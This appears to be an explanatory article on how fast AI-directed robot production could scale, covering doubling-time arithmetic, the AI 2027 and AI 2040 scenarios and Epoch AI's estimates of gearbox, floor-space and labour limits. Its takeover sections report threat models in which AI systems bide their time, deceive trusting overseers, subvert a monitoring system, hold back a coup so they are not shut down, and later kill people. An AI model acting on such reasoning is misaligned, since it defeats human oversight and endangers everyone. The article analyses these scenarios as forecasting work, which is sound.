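# Industrial explosion models: how fast AI-directed robot production could scale, and whether an AI takeover would have to wait for it

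## What is an industrial explosion, and what does a doubling time measure?

An industrial explosion is a period of accelerated growth in physical production that begins once robots and factories can make more robots and factories with little or no human labour. The new machines help make the next ones, so output keeps doubling for as long as energy and materials last. This has not happened yet. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described it under this name in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. In the better-known intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to start later, because physical work is harder to automate than computer work. They also expect it to be slower at first, because building a complex factory takes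 longer than training an AI system.

The main dispute is over speed. By Davidson and Hadshar's count, the number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy using existing production methods could double its physical output roughly every year, where today's economy needs decades. (Binder is a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and "fully automated" means that machines can do all the work, mental and physical, that production needs.)

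### Robots that build robots

Suppose a collection of mines, power plants, factories and robots can build a second collection equal to itself in a year. If growth continues at that rate, there will be two collections after one year, four after two years and eight after three. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes this loop by saying that twice as many robots can build twice as many, ignoring limits on resources.

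The machines have to reproduce as a group, but no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect an array of machines spread across many factories, each producing parts for machines that produce parts for other machines. The robots don't have to look like people either. Binder's automated workforce consists largely of robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on wheeled or other mobile bases.

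Factories already make equipment for other factories, but a limited supply of labour has kept this loop from producing runaway growth. A country that doubled its factories this year would have nobody to staff the new ones. However cheap machines become, Binder writes, "you cannot manufacture new workers". Binder also notes that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces today, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, which leaves little for expansion. Economists usually trace growth in the richest countries to new ideas because, when the workforce is more or less fixed, better methods are the main thing left to improve. An economy that could build its own workers could grow by making more of what it already has.

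The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek distinguish two effects that people often conflate when discussing AI. If production is fully automated, machines can replicate themselves, and this alone would raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research as well would let machines improve themselves, which would speed up the transformation but might not produce it on its own. The basic industrial explosion requires only self-replication.

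People could still do much of the physical work in the early stages. Davidson and Hadshar call the first stage AI-directed human labour, in which people do manual work under instructions from AI systems, for example through a phone or a headset. They guess, very roughly, that better direction and a shift of office workers into manual jobs could raise physical output about tenfold. This gain would come only once. The number of people available to work would stay roughly the same, so the loop would not be complete until robots took over the work.

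### Doubling times and growth rates

A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. If the quantity grows at a continuous yearly rate g, then after t years it has multiplied by e^(gt). Setting that equal to 2 gives the doubling time T:

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, a figure Binder uses in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), the doubling time is 0.87 years, or about ten months. A continuous rate of 0.8 is more than an 80% increase over the year, because the additions themselves grow in the meantime. The quantity ends the year at 2.2 times its starting level. (At the growth rates of ordinary economies this difference is too small to matter.)

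A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, since 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024. What that means in years depends entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Continuous growth rate per year | Multiple after one year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.39 | 4 | 5 years |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 2 | 10 years |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 1.4 | 20 years |
| 16 years | 0.043 | 1.04 | 160 years |

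The last row is close to the recent growth of the world economy. A thousandfold increase is also realistic to consider for robots. When Davidson and Hadshar wrote in May 2025, manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in all, so a thousandfold increase would mean up to 100 million.

The table assumes that growth starts immediately, but it may be delayed. With a starting delay of D years, the time to reach a multiple M is D + T × log₂(M), where log₂(M) is the number of doublings needed. An economy that starts growing after five years and then doubles every six months is about a thousand times larger by year ten, as is one that starts immediately and doubles every year. The delay matters more for smaller multiples. The economy that starts immediately is eight times larger after three years, while the delayed one takes six and a half. For the first few doublings, the starting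 date therefore matters at least as much as the doubling time.

Much like a delay, the amount of starting equipment affects when production reaches a given level, but not how fast it later grows. Starting with ten times as many robots saves a little over three doublings. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models investors diverting part of the ordinary economy's output into a sector run entirely by robots. It finds that diverting more shifts the whole path upward but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

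Construction lags, the delays between committing resources to a plant or machine and its first useful output, are different because they recur with every round of building. Binder points out that if the economy is doubling every ten months, capital tied up in a two-year building project produces nothing for more than a full doubling. Long lags therefore lengthen the doubling time.

A doubling time also differs from a robot's payback time, though the two are easy to confuse. Binder describes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour. It earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This does not mean robots will double every six weeks, because a robot's price today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Davidson and Hadshar liken this to paying rent. Once robot production outgrows the existing factories, the doubling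 time has to include building new ones, along with the mines and power plants that supply them.

### Four quantities that grow at different speeds

A claim such as "robots will double every year" can refer to the number of robots in use or the number made per year. Claims about "the economy" can refer to electricity, total physical output, or GDP. These quantities can grow at very different rates.

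Industrial robots show how the first two differ. According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), the industry's trade body, 5 million were at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, an increase of 11%, but the stock rose by only about 400,000 because many of the new robots replaced old ones. At these growth rates, the stock would double in about eight years and annual installations in six or seven.

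Over longer periods, robot production can stop growing while the stock of robots continues to grow. The IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports 542,000 installations in 2024, more than double the number ten years earlier but 2% below the 2022 record. Production therefore had no doubling time over those two years, but the stock could still grow as long as new robots outnumbered retired ones.

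In a sudden build-out the order reverses, and production doubles faster than the stock. If annual production doubled every year from its 2025 level and no robots were retired, it would reach 1.2 million in the first year, 2.4 million in the second and 4.8 million in the third. The stock would grow from 5 million to 6.2, then 8.6, then 13.4 million. It would first double during the third year, when factories would be making eight times as many robots as in 2025. If the build-out continued, the stock would eventually grow at the same rate as production. Early on, though, a forecast of robots made per year can sound far more dramatic than a forecast of robots in use, even when both describe the same events.

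Robot production can grow by a huge multiple while electricity generation grows by a modest one, because generation is already a big part of the economy and needs a great deal of equipment to expand. In Binder's model of the transition, robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions of machines within a few years, while electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

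Total physical output covers everything the economy makes. Binder does not convert it into GDP because GDP adds goods together at their market prices, and the prices of machine-made goods would collapse in an industrial explosion. A vast increase in steel, vehicles and buildings might therefore look small in money terms. Physical output is also a better guide than GDP to military strength and material living standards.

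All four quantities share one doubling time only when every part of the economy grows at the same rate. Binder's figure of roughly a year applies to that case. It describes an economy already concentrated on machinery, materials and energy, which is very different from today's.

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics of an economy whose parts all grow at the same rate is older than AI. John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, first presented at Princeton in 1932 and published in English in 1945, described an economy in which goods are used to make other goods. It assumed that labour could expand without limit and proved that the available production methods determine a single rate of expansion. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) assumed that the number of machine workers could grow as fast as demand for them, and found that growth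 in world output would rise from 4.3% to 45% a year, so that output would double in 18 months rather than 16 years. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman described how converted car factories and people doing physical work directed by AI systems could build the first waves of robots, whose numbers would then double in less than a year and later in months. In 2025, Davidson and Hadshar divided this kind of expansion into stages and tentatively estimated the first robot doubling times at around a year.

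Binder's later calculations with government data give similar results. This agreement is some evidence, but weaker than a series of independent results would be. Hanson's 45% depends on computer prices continuing to halve every two years, while Binder holds technology fixed. Shulman's figure depends on large cost reductions that he expects from AI management and mass production. The more recent estimates are also not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting one of their two methods, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments.

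### Waiting or striking early

Much of the interest in doubling times comes from people worried about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Takeover does not have to involve human extinction, and the two have different industrial requirements.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed a test for the more demanding case in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI systems pass if, were every human to die suddenly, they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely, maintaining and expanding their own chips, power supply, robots and factories. Systems that pass have what can be called industrial independence. Skill alone would not be enough, because if AI systems knew how to run a power plant through robots but people still did the work, the robots needed to replace them might not exist when the people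 died.

Cotra observes that AI systems that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy themselves. A post by the research group AI Impacts makes the weaker claim that such a system would put its own supply chain at risk. But Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could seize control and rule securely while still depending on people for key physical tasks. An early strike is an attempt to take power before industrial independence, when the AI systems have little physical infrastructure of their own.

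The doubling time affects this choice because it helps determine how long the wait would be. AI systems that wanted power could hold back while companies built more robots for ordinary commercial reasons. In the meantime, people might discover their aims, or retrain or replace the systems. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 10% each year and that independence requires a thousandfold increase in robots. With six-month doublings, the wait is five years and the systems have a 59% chance of avoiding all three outcomes. With two-year doublings, the wait is twenty years and the chance falls to 12%. Slower growth therefore gives people more time to find a problem, but it also makes an early strike relatively more attractive to a system that thinks it could succeed.

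The starting date may matter even more than the doubling time. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thought industrial independence more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median was fifty. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so doubling every year instead of every two years would save about ten years, a quarter of the forty-year gap between their forecasts. An early strike by AI might come before either industrial independence or the first doubling.

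## What does AI 2027 assume about its robot build-out?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of an AI that waits for robots before it attacks. It forecasts the next few years through a fictional timeline, though its authors call much of it guesswork. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research during 2027 and is soon close to building systems smarter than any person. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues with an AI that is secretly pursuing its own aims. In the "slowdown" ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to stop and rebuild the AI so that people can read its reasoning. Robot factories spread quickly in both endings.

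### From car plants to a million robots a month

The slowdown ending gives the fuller account of how the build-out starts. In February 2028 the United States and China announce special economic zones, where the government waives the usual red tape so that a robot economy can grow quickly. AI systems design the new robots at superhuman speed, but the build-out is still limited by the need to buy, assemble and move equipment. US factories build roughly one million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that converting 10% of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and can buy the plants with a fraction of a percent of its shares.

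OpenBrain expects to make a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, ten times the previous figure. If one robot takes the place of one car on the production line, that would need every car factory in the country. The scenario includes no calculation that gets from 100,000 to a million. The definition of a robot may explain part of the gap, since the million includes humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment, and many of the machines can't move around.

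In the race ending, production reaches a million robots a month at the end of 2028, about half a year later than in the slowdown ending. An AI called Agent-5 has persuaded American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AIs have made the same argument about America in Beijing. Huge numbers of displaced workers move to the zones for high pay, and Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct them in every detail of factory construction. Most of the new capacity is used to build more.

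A million a month is 12 million a year, about twenty times the number of industrial robots the world's factories installed in 2025. The increase is far greater for humanoids, since Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts 2025 humanoid production at roughly 16,000.

### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones would take about a year to double if they had to supply themselves. The zones double faster because they can trade with the ordinary economy. They expect trade to help most at the start, when the robot economy is small and there is plenty of existing equipment to buy or strip for parts, and to help less as the robot economy outgrows what people can sell to it.

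AI 2027's main evidence for the one-year figure is a rough calculation about a car factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet of floor space and makes 750,000 vehicles a year. At about two tons each, they weigh 1.5 million tons in total. AI 2027 estimates the plant's weight from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor space. At the same weight per square foot, the plant would weigh about 590,000 tons, though it is probably lighter because a tall building needs stronger supports. The plant therefore produces its own weight in cars in less than five months.

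This calculation is weaker evidence than it sounds because, like a robot's payback time, it leaves out the mills, mines and power stations that supply the factory. It also measures only the output of cars, while an economy that copies itself has to make presses, machine tools and buildings, some of which take far longer to produce than a car of the same weight. The calculation does show that a modern factory can process a great deal of material relative to its size. Supporting a one-year doubling time for the whole economy would require accounting that includes the suppliers, as Binder attempts.

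AI 2027 also notes that plants and insects can double in weeks, and that a robot economy might eventually do the same. It describes a hypothetical engineered alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. It calls all of this hard to predict, and the examples show only that physics permits fast reproduction. For more detail, it refers readers to a Forethought report that its authors "basically agree with", so AI 2027's figure shouldn't count as independent support for Forethought's.

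Over the whole story, economic growth speeds up roughly 30 times (about 1.5 orders of magnitude). An economy that doubled every twenty years at the start would double every seven or eight months by the end.

That pace is hard to square with what happens next. Suppose production stands at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and keeps doubling every seven to twelve months. By mid-2030 the factories would have made roughly 30 to 50 million more robots. If each did the work of five people, they could replace at most 250 million workers, out of a world workforce of more than three billion. Yet by early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and people have known for months that they are obsolete. Making the 600 million robots needed to replace everyone by mid-2030 would take doublings about every two and a half months. The story therefore seems to rely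 on the much faster growth that its authors describe as an eventual possibility. (AI systems that only wanted to keep themselves running could manage with fewer robots, since they would not need to replace hairdressers or most farmers.)

### Which assumptions have arguments behind them

The build-out depends on several things happening in turn: very capable AI, political permission, converted factories, robots that work, and enough power and parts.

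AI 2027 devotes far more argument to the arrival of superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at every kind of thinking) than to anything physical. Most of the story before the two endings concerns AI research, and separate forecasts support it. In the post that launched the scenario, the AI Futures Project, which produced it, called the progress during 2027 to AI that outperforms people at all tasks roughly its median guess, but thought that progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. Any delay would push back the start of the whole robot economy. In the slowdown ending, conversion does not strictly need superintelligence to begin, because it starts in February 2028 with an AI that beats top experts at nearly every cognitive task, two months before its superintelligent successor.

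In AI 2027, both governments waive their rules because each fears that the other will build a robot army first. That is a real argument, but the slowdown ending also describes a public that mostly wants AI to stop, with OpenBrain's net approval around −20% and populists demanding stricter controls. AI 2027 assumes that military fear outweighs this opposition. It does not work through the local disputes over land, water and pollution that hold up ordinary factories, though the zones are meant to override them.

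Converting factories has a precedent in the Second World War, when the United States and other countries switched car plants to making planes and tanks and redirected raw materials and transport to match. AI 2027 assumes a changeover about five times faster, so a conversion that took two years then would take about five months.

AI 2027 responds to the objection that no industry has ever converted so quickly by arguing that almost a million superintelligences would manage the work. They would tell each worker which piece to install, talk to every supplier and track every delivery. AI 2027 cites a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. It takes this remark with "a massive grain of salt", and says that its projected growth would otherwise be much faster.

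Better management could plausibly remove a lot of waiting, since factories lose time to late parts, poor instructions and people who don't know what the next team needs. It can't remove the time a machine tool takes to cut metal or concrete takes to set. A data centre is a poor test because its builders can buy finished chips and install them. The wartime example shows that a determined government can change what existing factories make, but it doesn't show that the number of factories can double year after year, and car plants can only be converted once.

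AI 2027 gives less support for its assumptions about the robots themselves. In its scenario, the new machines match or exceed human dexterity for most types of movement by May 2028, three months after the zones are announced. AI 2027 concedes that the AI designers still need real-world experiments, but expects them to need far fewer than human roboticists do. It also cites excellent simulations and data from the large robot fleets that it expects companies such as Tesla to have built by 2027. These are reasons to expect faster progress, but they don't establish that three months is enough, or that a robot that performs well in tests would run for thousands of hours without breaking.

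A reader with long experience of industrial sites argued that factory work that looks basic, such as folding sheet metal, can be very hard to automate, and that many simple-sounding tasks need a specialist. The reader thought a factory that builds factories would take years to get running even in an extremely aggressive case, with permits, raw materials and logistics as major obstacles. Defenders of the scenario reply that if AI can fully automate AI research, it is probably also close to controlling robots that can build mines and power plants.

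If five assumptions are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, all five will hold only about a third of the time. If superintelligence makes the other four much more likely, the combined chance is closer to that of superintelligence alone. But the five still can't be treated as a single assumption, because intelligence helps more with designing a robot than with producing enough gearboxes.

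AI 2027 mostly describes where the robot economy would get its power and parts. Robot factories rely on human mines and suppliers until the robot economy is as large as the human one. By then, the factories have made huge quantities of mining equipment and solar panels, and possibly fusion plants. To address the concern that raw materials would run out, AI 2027 suggests that superintelligences would have found new mines, developed better ways to process ore and sent robots to strip minerals from the seabed. It does not estimate how long any of this would take to build.

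Electricity is a more serious problem because the dates are so close together. Even the fastest gas plant construction would take a few years, while the zones go from announcement to full operation in months. Converting an existing car plant partly avoids this, since the plant already has a grid connection. New factories in the zones and the data centres that run the AI don't have that advantage. Defenders answer that shortages of power and chips do slow growth in these scenarios, but not enough to prevent the rates described. That may be right, but it depends on construction times and quantities that AI 2027 does not give.

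### Control first, extinction later

The two endings place the build-out differently in relation to the AI's rise to power:

| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Agent-5 gains autonomy; people probably lose their last chance of control | OpenBrain works on a more transparent AI |
| February 2028 | Agent-5 is already an adviser across the US government | Both countries announce zones; OpenBrain starts converting car plants |
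| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 reaches the public and begins to transform the economy | Zones are running; OpenBrain's target is a million robots a month |
| End of 2028 | Zones make a million robots a month | Robots and factories are still growing exponentially |
| Late 2029 | Zones are overcrowded, and new ones open worldwide | Robots are commonplace |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone | People still run the government, at least formally |

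In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI kills people after it no longer needs them. By late 2029 a few niche industries still trade with the robot economy, supplying goods such as old equipment for scrap, and everyone else either pretends to work or lives on a generous basic income. AI 2027 doesn't apply Cotra's test, but the story clearly implies that the machines would pass it. The AI then expands around people for about three months, finds that they are in its way, and releases biological weapons.

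Agent-5 wins control before the special economic zones exist and before the new robots are mass-produced. It does this through persuasion, useful advice and a monitoring system it has subverted. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Human extinction, which does have to wait for the robots, comes more than two years after the takeover.

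In AI 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027. It holds back because people might still manage to "pull the plug", and because it cares far more about reliability than speed. A delay of a few years would lose it only a tiny share of the resources it hopes to gather in space. Waiting also carries little risk because the people who might catch it already trust it.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's AI remains loyal to the committee that controls it. The Chinese AI does not share its government's aims, and around 2030 it helps overthrow that government in a bloodless coup assisted by drones. Robots spread about as fast as in the race ending, so whether humanity survives in the two stories depends on whether OpenBrain's training worked.

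### What changes in AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled *Plan A* that recommends a course of action. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, about two years later than in *AI 2027*. The group chose a definite date for the story, though its stated range for smarter-than-human AI is still one to ten years. It does not expect governments to follow the plan, but it presents the plan's effects as predictions, including very fast physical growth.

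In the scenario's economic model, world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, which is 7.6 doublings, or one about every sixteen months. Growth would be faster without the severe limits on AI progress and robot production that governments have negotiated. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which accompanies an interview with Kokotajlo, describes the economy as roughly doubling every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Both rates are close to the initial growth rate of AI 2027's supposedly uncontrolled economy.

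Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some writing to the new scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that its governments confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. The zones in AI 2027 help governments build faster with fewer rules, while these let rivals check what each other is building. The reason is that, at these speeds, a modest difference in growth rates becomes a military threat. In Alexander's example, if the US economy grew 150% a year and China's 100%, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years and could crush its rival.

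In the plan, a yearly payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, doubling every four months. The payment is tied to computing power, and the dollar figures are adjusted for extreme falls in the price of other goods, so it does not measure robots or factories. It also grows far faster than GDP does over the decade.

Economists and other writers have objected to growth on this scale. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the scenario's economic argument weak even for someone who accepts its technological one. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, do not address AI 2040 by name, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI capabilities to keep exploding. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Their forecast conflicts with a 200-fold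 rise in GDP, but it does not rule out an industrial explosion, because GDP can understate growth in physical output.

Another objection is that the argument may be circular. Rapid compute growth needs new chip plants, power stations and grid connections, which robots could build quickly. But robots that can do such work may need better AI, which in turn needs more compute. AI 2027 largely avoids this problem because its superintelligence appears before the robots and runs on data centres that people have already built. AI 2040 is more vulnerable to it because, as commenters on the AI Futures Project's launch post noted, governments in that scenario hold back better algorithms and most AI progress comes from more computing power.

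A model can include a feedback loop without circular reasoning if something outside the loop can start it. Here, the start would come from ordinary construction by human workers, paid for by ordinary investors. That construction could stall if AI spending fell sharply for several years or if chip and power shortages lasted longer than expected. Defenders think a funding collapse is possible but unlikely, because they expect AI companies' revenue to keep growing as they automate office work. Running the growth model with no robot labour until some later date would show directly how much of the compute growth remains.

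## How many robots could today's factories, suppliers and workers produce?

AI 2027's million robots a month depends on superintelligent managers. Knowing how many robots people could build without them helps show how much that assumption matters. In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published an estimate by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks, so that demand is almost unlimited and money is no obstacle. They also assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers still run everything, and that robots don't yet help much to build other robots. Denain and Rivière look both at how fast production has grown in the past and at which parts and factories a much larger industry would need.

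### What the world makes now

Growth rates differ enormously between types of robot. Epoch AI gives these estimates:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

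Epoch AI doubts that humanoid production will keep doubling every six months, which would bring it to about 75 million a year by 2031. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Quadrupeds are a better guide to future growth, since companies already use them for inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers now sell basic models for about $1,600.

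Growth in humanoid robots has barely slowed so far. The market-research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 humanoids installed in 2025, according to Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026). This matches Epoch AI's figure. Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). It counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the 2025 figure, or a doubling roughly every seven months.

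These counts are uncertain. A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance put shipments by Chinese companies alone above 30,000 for the same six months, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). But both research firms agree that shipments more than tripled in a year.

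It is less clear that the robots are useful. Counterpoint attributes most of the latest growth to places such as theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses are still running trials. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) describes production as outrunning proven demand. So the recent figures are decent evidence that companies can manufacture humanoids in growing numbers, but not that the humanoids could staff a factory. Smart Analytics Global expects 60,000 shipments in 2026 and half a million a year by 2030. At that rate, shipments would double about every sixteen months, more slowly than they have recently.

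Installations of robotic arms, which already do real factory work, are growing much more slowly. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that rate, annual installations would take ten years to double. NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026) cites official Chinese figures that show much faster growth, with 635,056 industrial robots produced between January and July 2026, up 28.5% on the year before. At that rate, output would double in under three years. But that is more robots in seven months than the IFR counted worldwide in all of 2025, so the Chinese statistics presumably cover more kinds of machine.

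A single large buyer could also change the trend for robot arms. Toyota thinks it may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, most of them conventional industrial machines, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). That is about two-thirds of a year's installations worldwide, though Toyota has not approved a budget or set a period for the purchases.

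### What happens when demand jumps

None of these trends includes a sudden leap in what robots can do. To estimate the effect of such a leap, Epoch AI looked at wars, when governments wanted far more of some complicated product than factories were making. The table shows the factor by which yearly output grew each year before and after each demand shock. The last column divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

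| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

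(FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.)

Epoch AI concludes that shocks speed up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. That range covers planes, tanks and shells but leaves out the two extremes, synthetic rubber and Ukrainian drones, which are arguably special cases. The United States built its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, which took four years even with huge government spending. Ukraine's drone makers started in small workshops and reached more than 2 million drones a year without needing purpose-built factories.

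Output of robotic arms, for example, currently grows by a factor of about 1.09 each year, doubling every eight years. A shock that multiplied this growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 would raise it to between 1.5 and 2.4, so output would double every 10 to 20 months. Epoch AI's corresponding estimates of doubling time are 10–16 months for mature types of robot as a group and 5–8 months for quadrupeds.

For humanoids, Epoch AI supposes that the shock comes at the end of 2027. By then, growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months and production has reached about 200,000 a year. Recent figures fit this path well. The third quarter's 16,000 humanoids amount to 64,000 a year, which would grow to 200,000 in late 2027 if it doubled every nine months. After the shock, the wartime speed-up would multiply output by roughly 3.5 to 5.5 each year, to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030.

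The method assumes that a shock multiplies whatever growth a product already had, so a slow-growing product stays slower than a fast-growing one. But rubber production, which wasn't growing at all before the war, afterwards grew faster than tank production, so the estimate for robotic arms could easily be too low. It could also be too high, because a wartime government could order car plants to stop making cars, and no government has yet had a reason to do that for robots. Epoch AI is unsure whether its cases are optimistic or pessimistic. Demand for machines that can replace manual workers could be far larger than demand for tanks, but the size of demand isn't enough to predict which part will run out first.

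### The scarcest part is a gearbox

A robot's joints need to turn more slowly than an electric motor does, and with more turning force, or torque. A reducer is a gearbox between the motor and the joint that reduces speed and increases torque. With a ratio of 50 to 1, the joint turns once for every 50 turns of the motor, with nearly 50 times the torque. This lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, and they have to be precise, because any looseness at the hip or shoulder becomes a larger error at the hand.

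Epoch AI divides the world's yearly output of each type by the number in a fairly simple humanoid:

| Type of reducer | Typical use | Made per year | Per humanoid | Humanoids this would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Load-bearing joints such as thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

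Each robot needs all three types, so the scarcest type limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times production in 2025 but only eight times the rate in the third quarter of 2026. If humanoid output doubled every nine months and reducer output stayed flat, the industry would reach the limit around the end of 2028.

In practice it would hit the limit sooner, because the calculation assumes that every reducer in the world goes to humanoids, when industrial arms and quadrupeds need them too. More dexterous hands could also triple the number of reducers in each robot, which would cut the limit to about 170,000.

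Reducer output is unlikely to stay flat, though. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of chipmaking, and don't need clean rooms. Chinese companies are already investing heavily and accepting lower profits than the established Japanese suppliers. Epoch AI expects output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 based on existing plans, enough for roughly 1.5–3 million humanoids a year. It considers a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, enough for 5–15 million a year.

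Other parts would start to limit production at these volumes. Today's output of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure the force on a joint and its exact position, is enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year. Output of planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push, is enough for 1.5 million, and output of servo motors for about 4.5 million. Making 10 million humanoids a year would therefore take between two and eight times today's output of these parts, and 20 times today's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. Epoch AI warns that public data on these parts are scarce and that true output is probably higher. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring would not limit production, because other industries already buy them in vast numbers.

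### Floor space, staff and building time

For factory space, Epoch AI starts from RoboFab, a plant where the American company Agility Robotics makes humanoids. It has 70,000 square feet of floor space and a target of 10,000 robots a year. Epoch AI assumes that 60% of the target is realistic, which gives 6,000 robots, or about 0.09 per square foot. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, so the figure is at least reasonable. Then:

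10,000,000 humanoids ÷ 0.09 per square foot ≈ 110 million square feet

That is about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The calculation's weak point is its figure of 6,000 robots a year for RoboFab, which currently makes only 150–500.

A newer plant gives a second estimate. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a humanoid factory in Liuzhou with 14,000 square metres of space and a capacity of 10,000 robots a year, according to Global Times' *Robots building robots*. That is about 0.07 robots a year per square foot, so producing 10 million a year would need about 150 million square feet. This too is a rated capacity, and nobody has yet shown that the plant can sustain it.

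The plant's stated pace is one robot every ten minutes. At that pace, it could make 10,000 robots in less than 1,700 hours, or roughly one shift a day for a year. Running day and night, it could make up to 50,000 a year if it had enough parts. At that output per square foot, 30 million square feet would be enough to make 10 million humanoids a year. Floor space is probably less of a limit than the supply of reducers.

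Labour looks like an even weaker constraint. Epoch AI estimates that building the 20 large plants would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000–120,000 people, most of whom wouldn't need advanced skills. Staffing might be much higher, since scaling up RoboFab's planned staff of 500 to 110 million square feet gives nearly 800,000. Epoch AI sets this comparison aside because large plants need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 would be a tiny share of the world's workforce, and companies could train them during construction.

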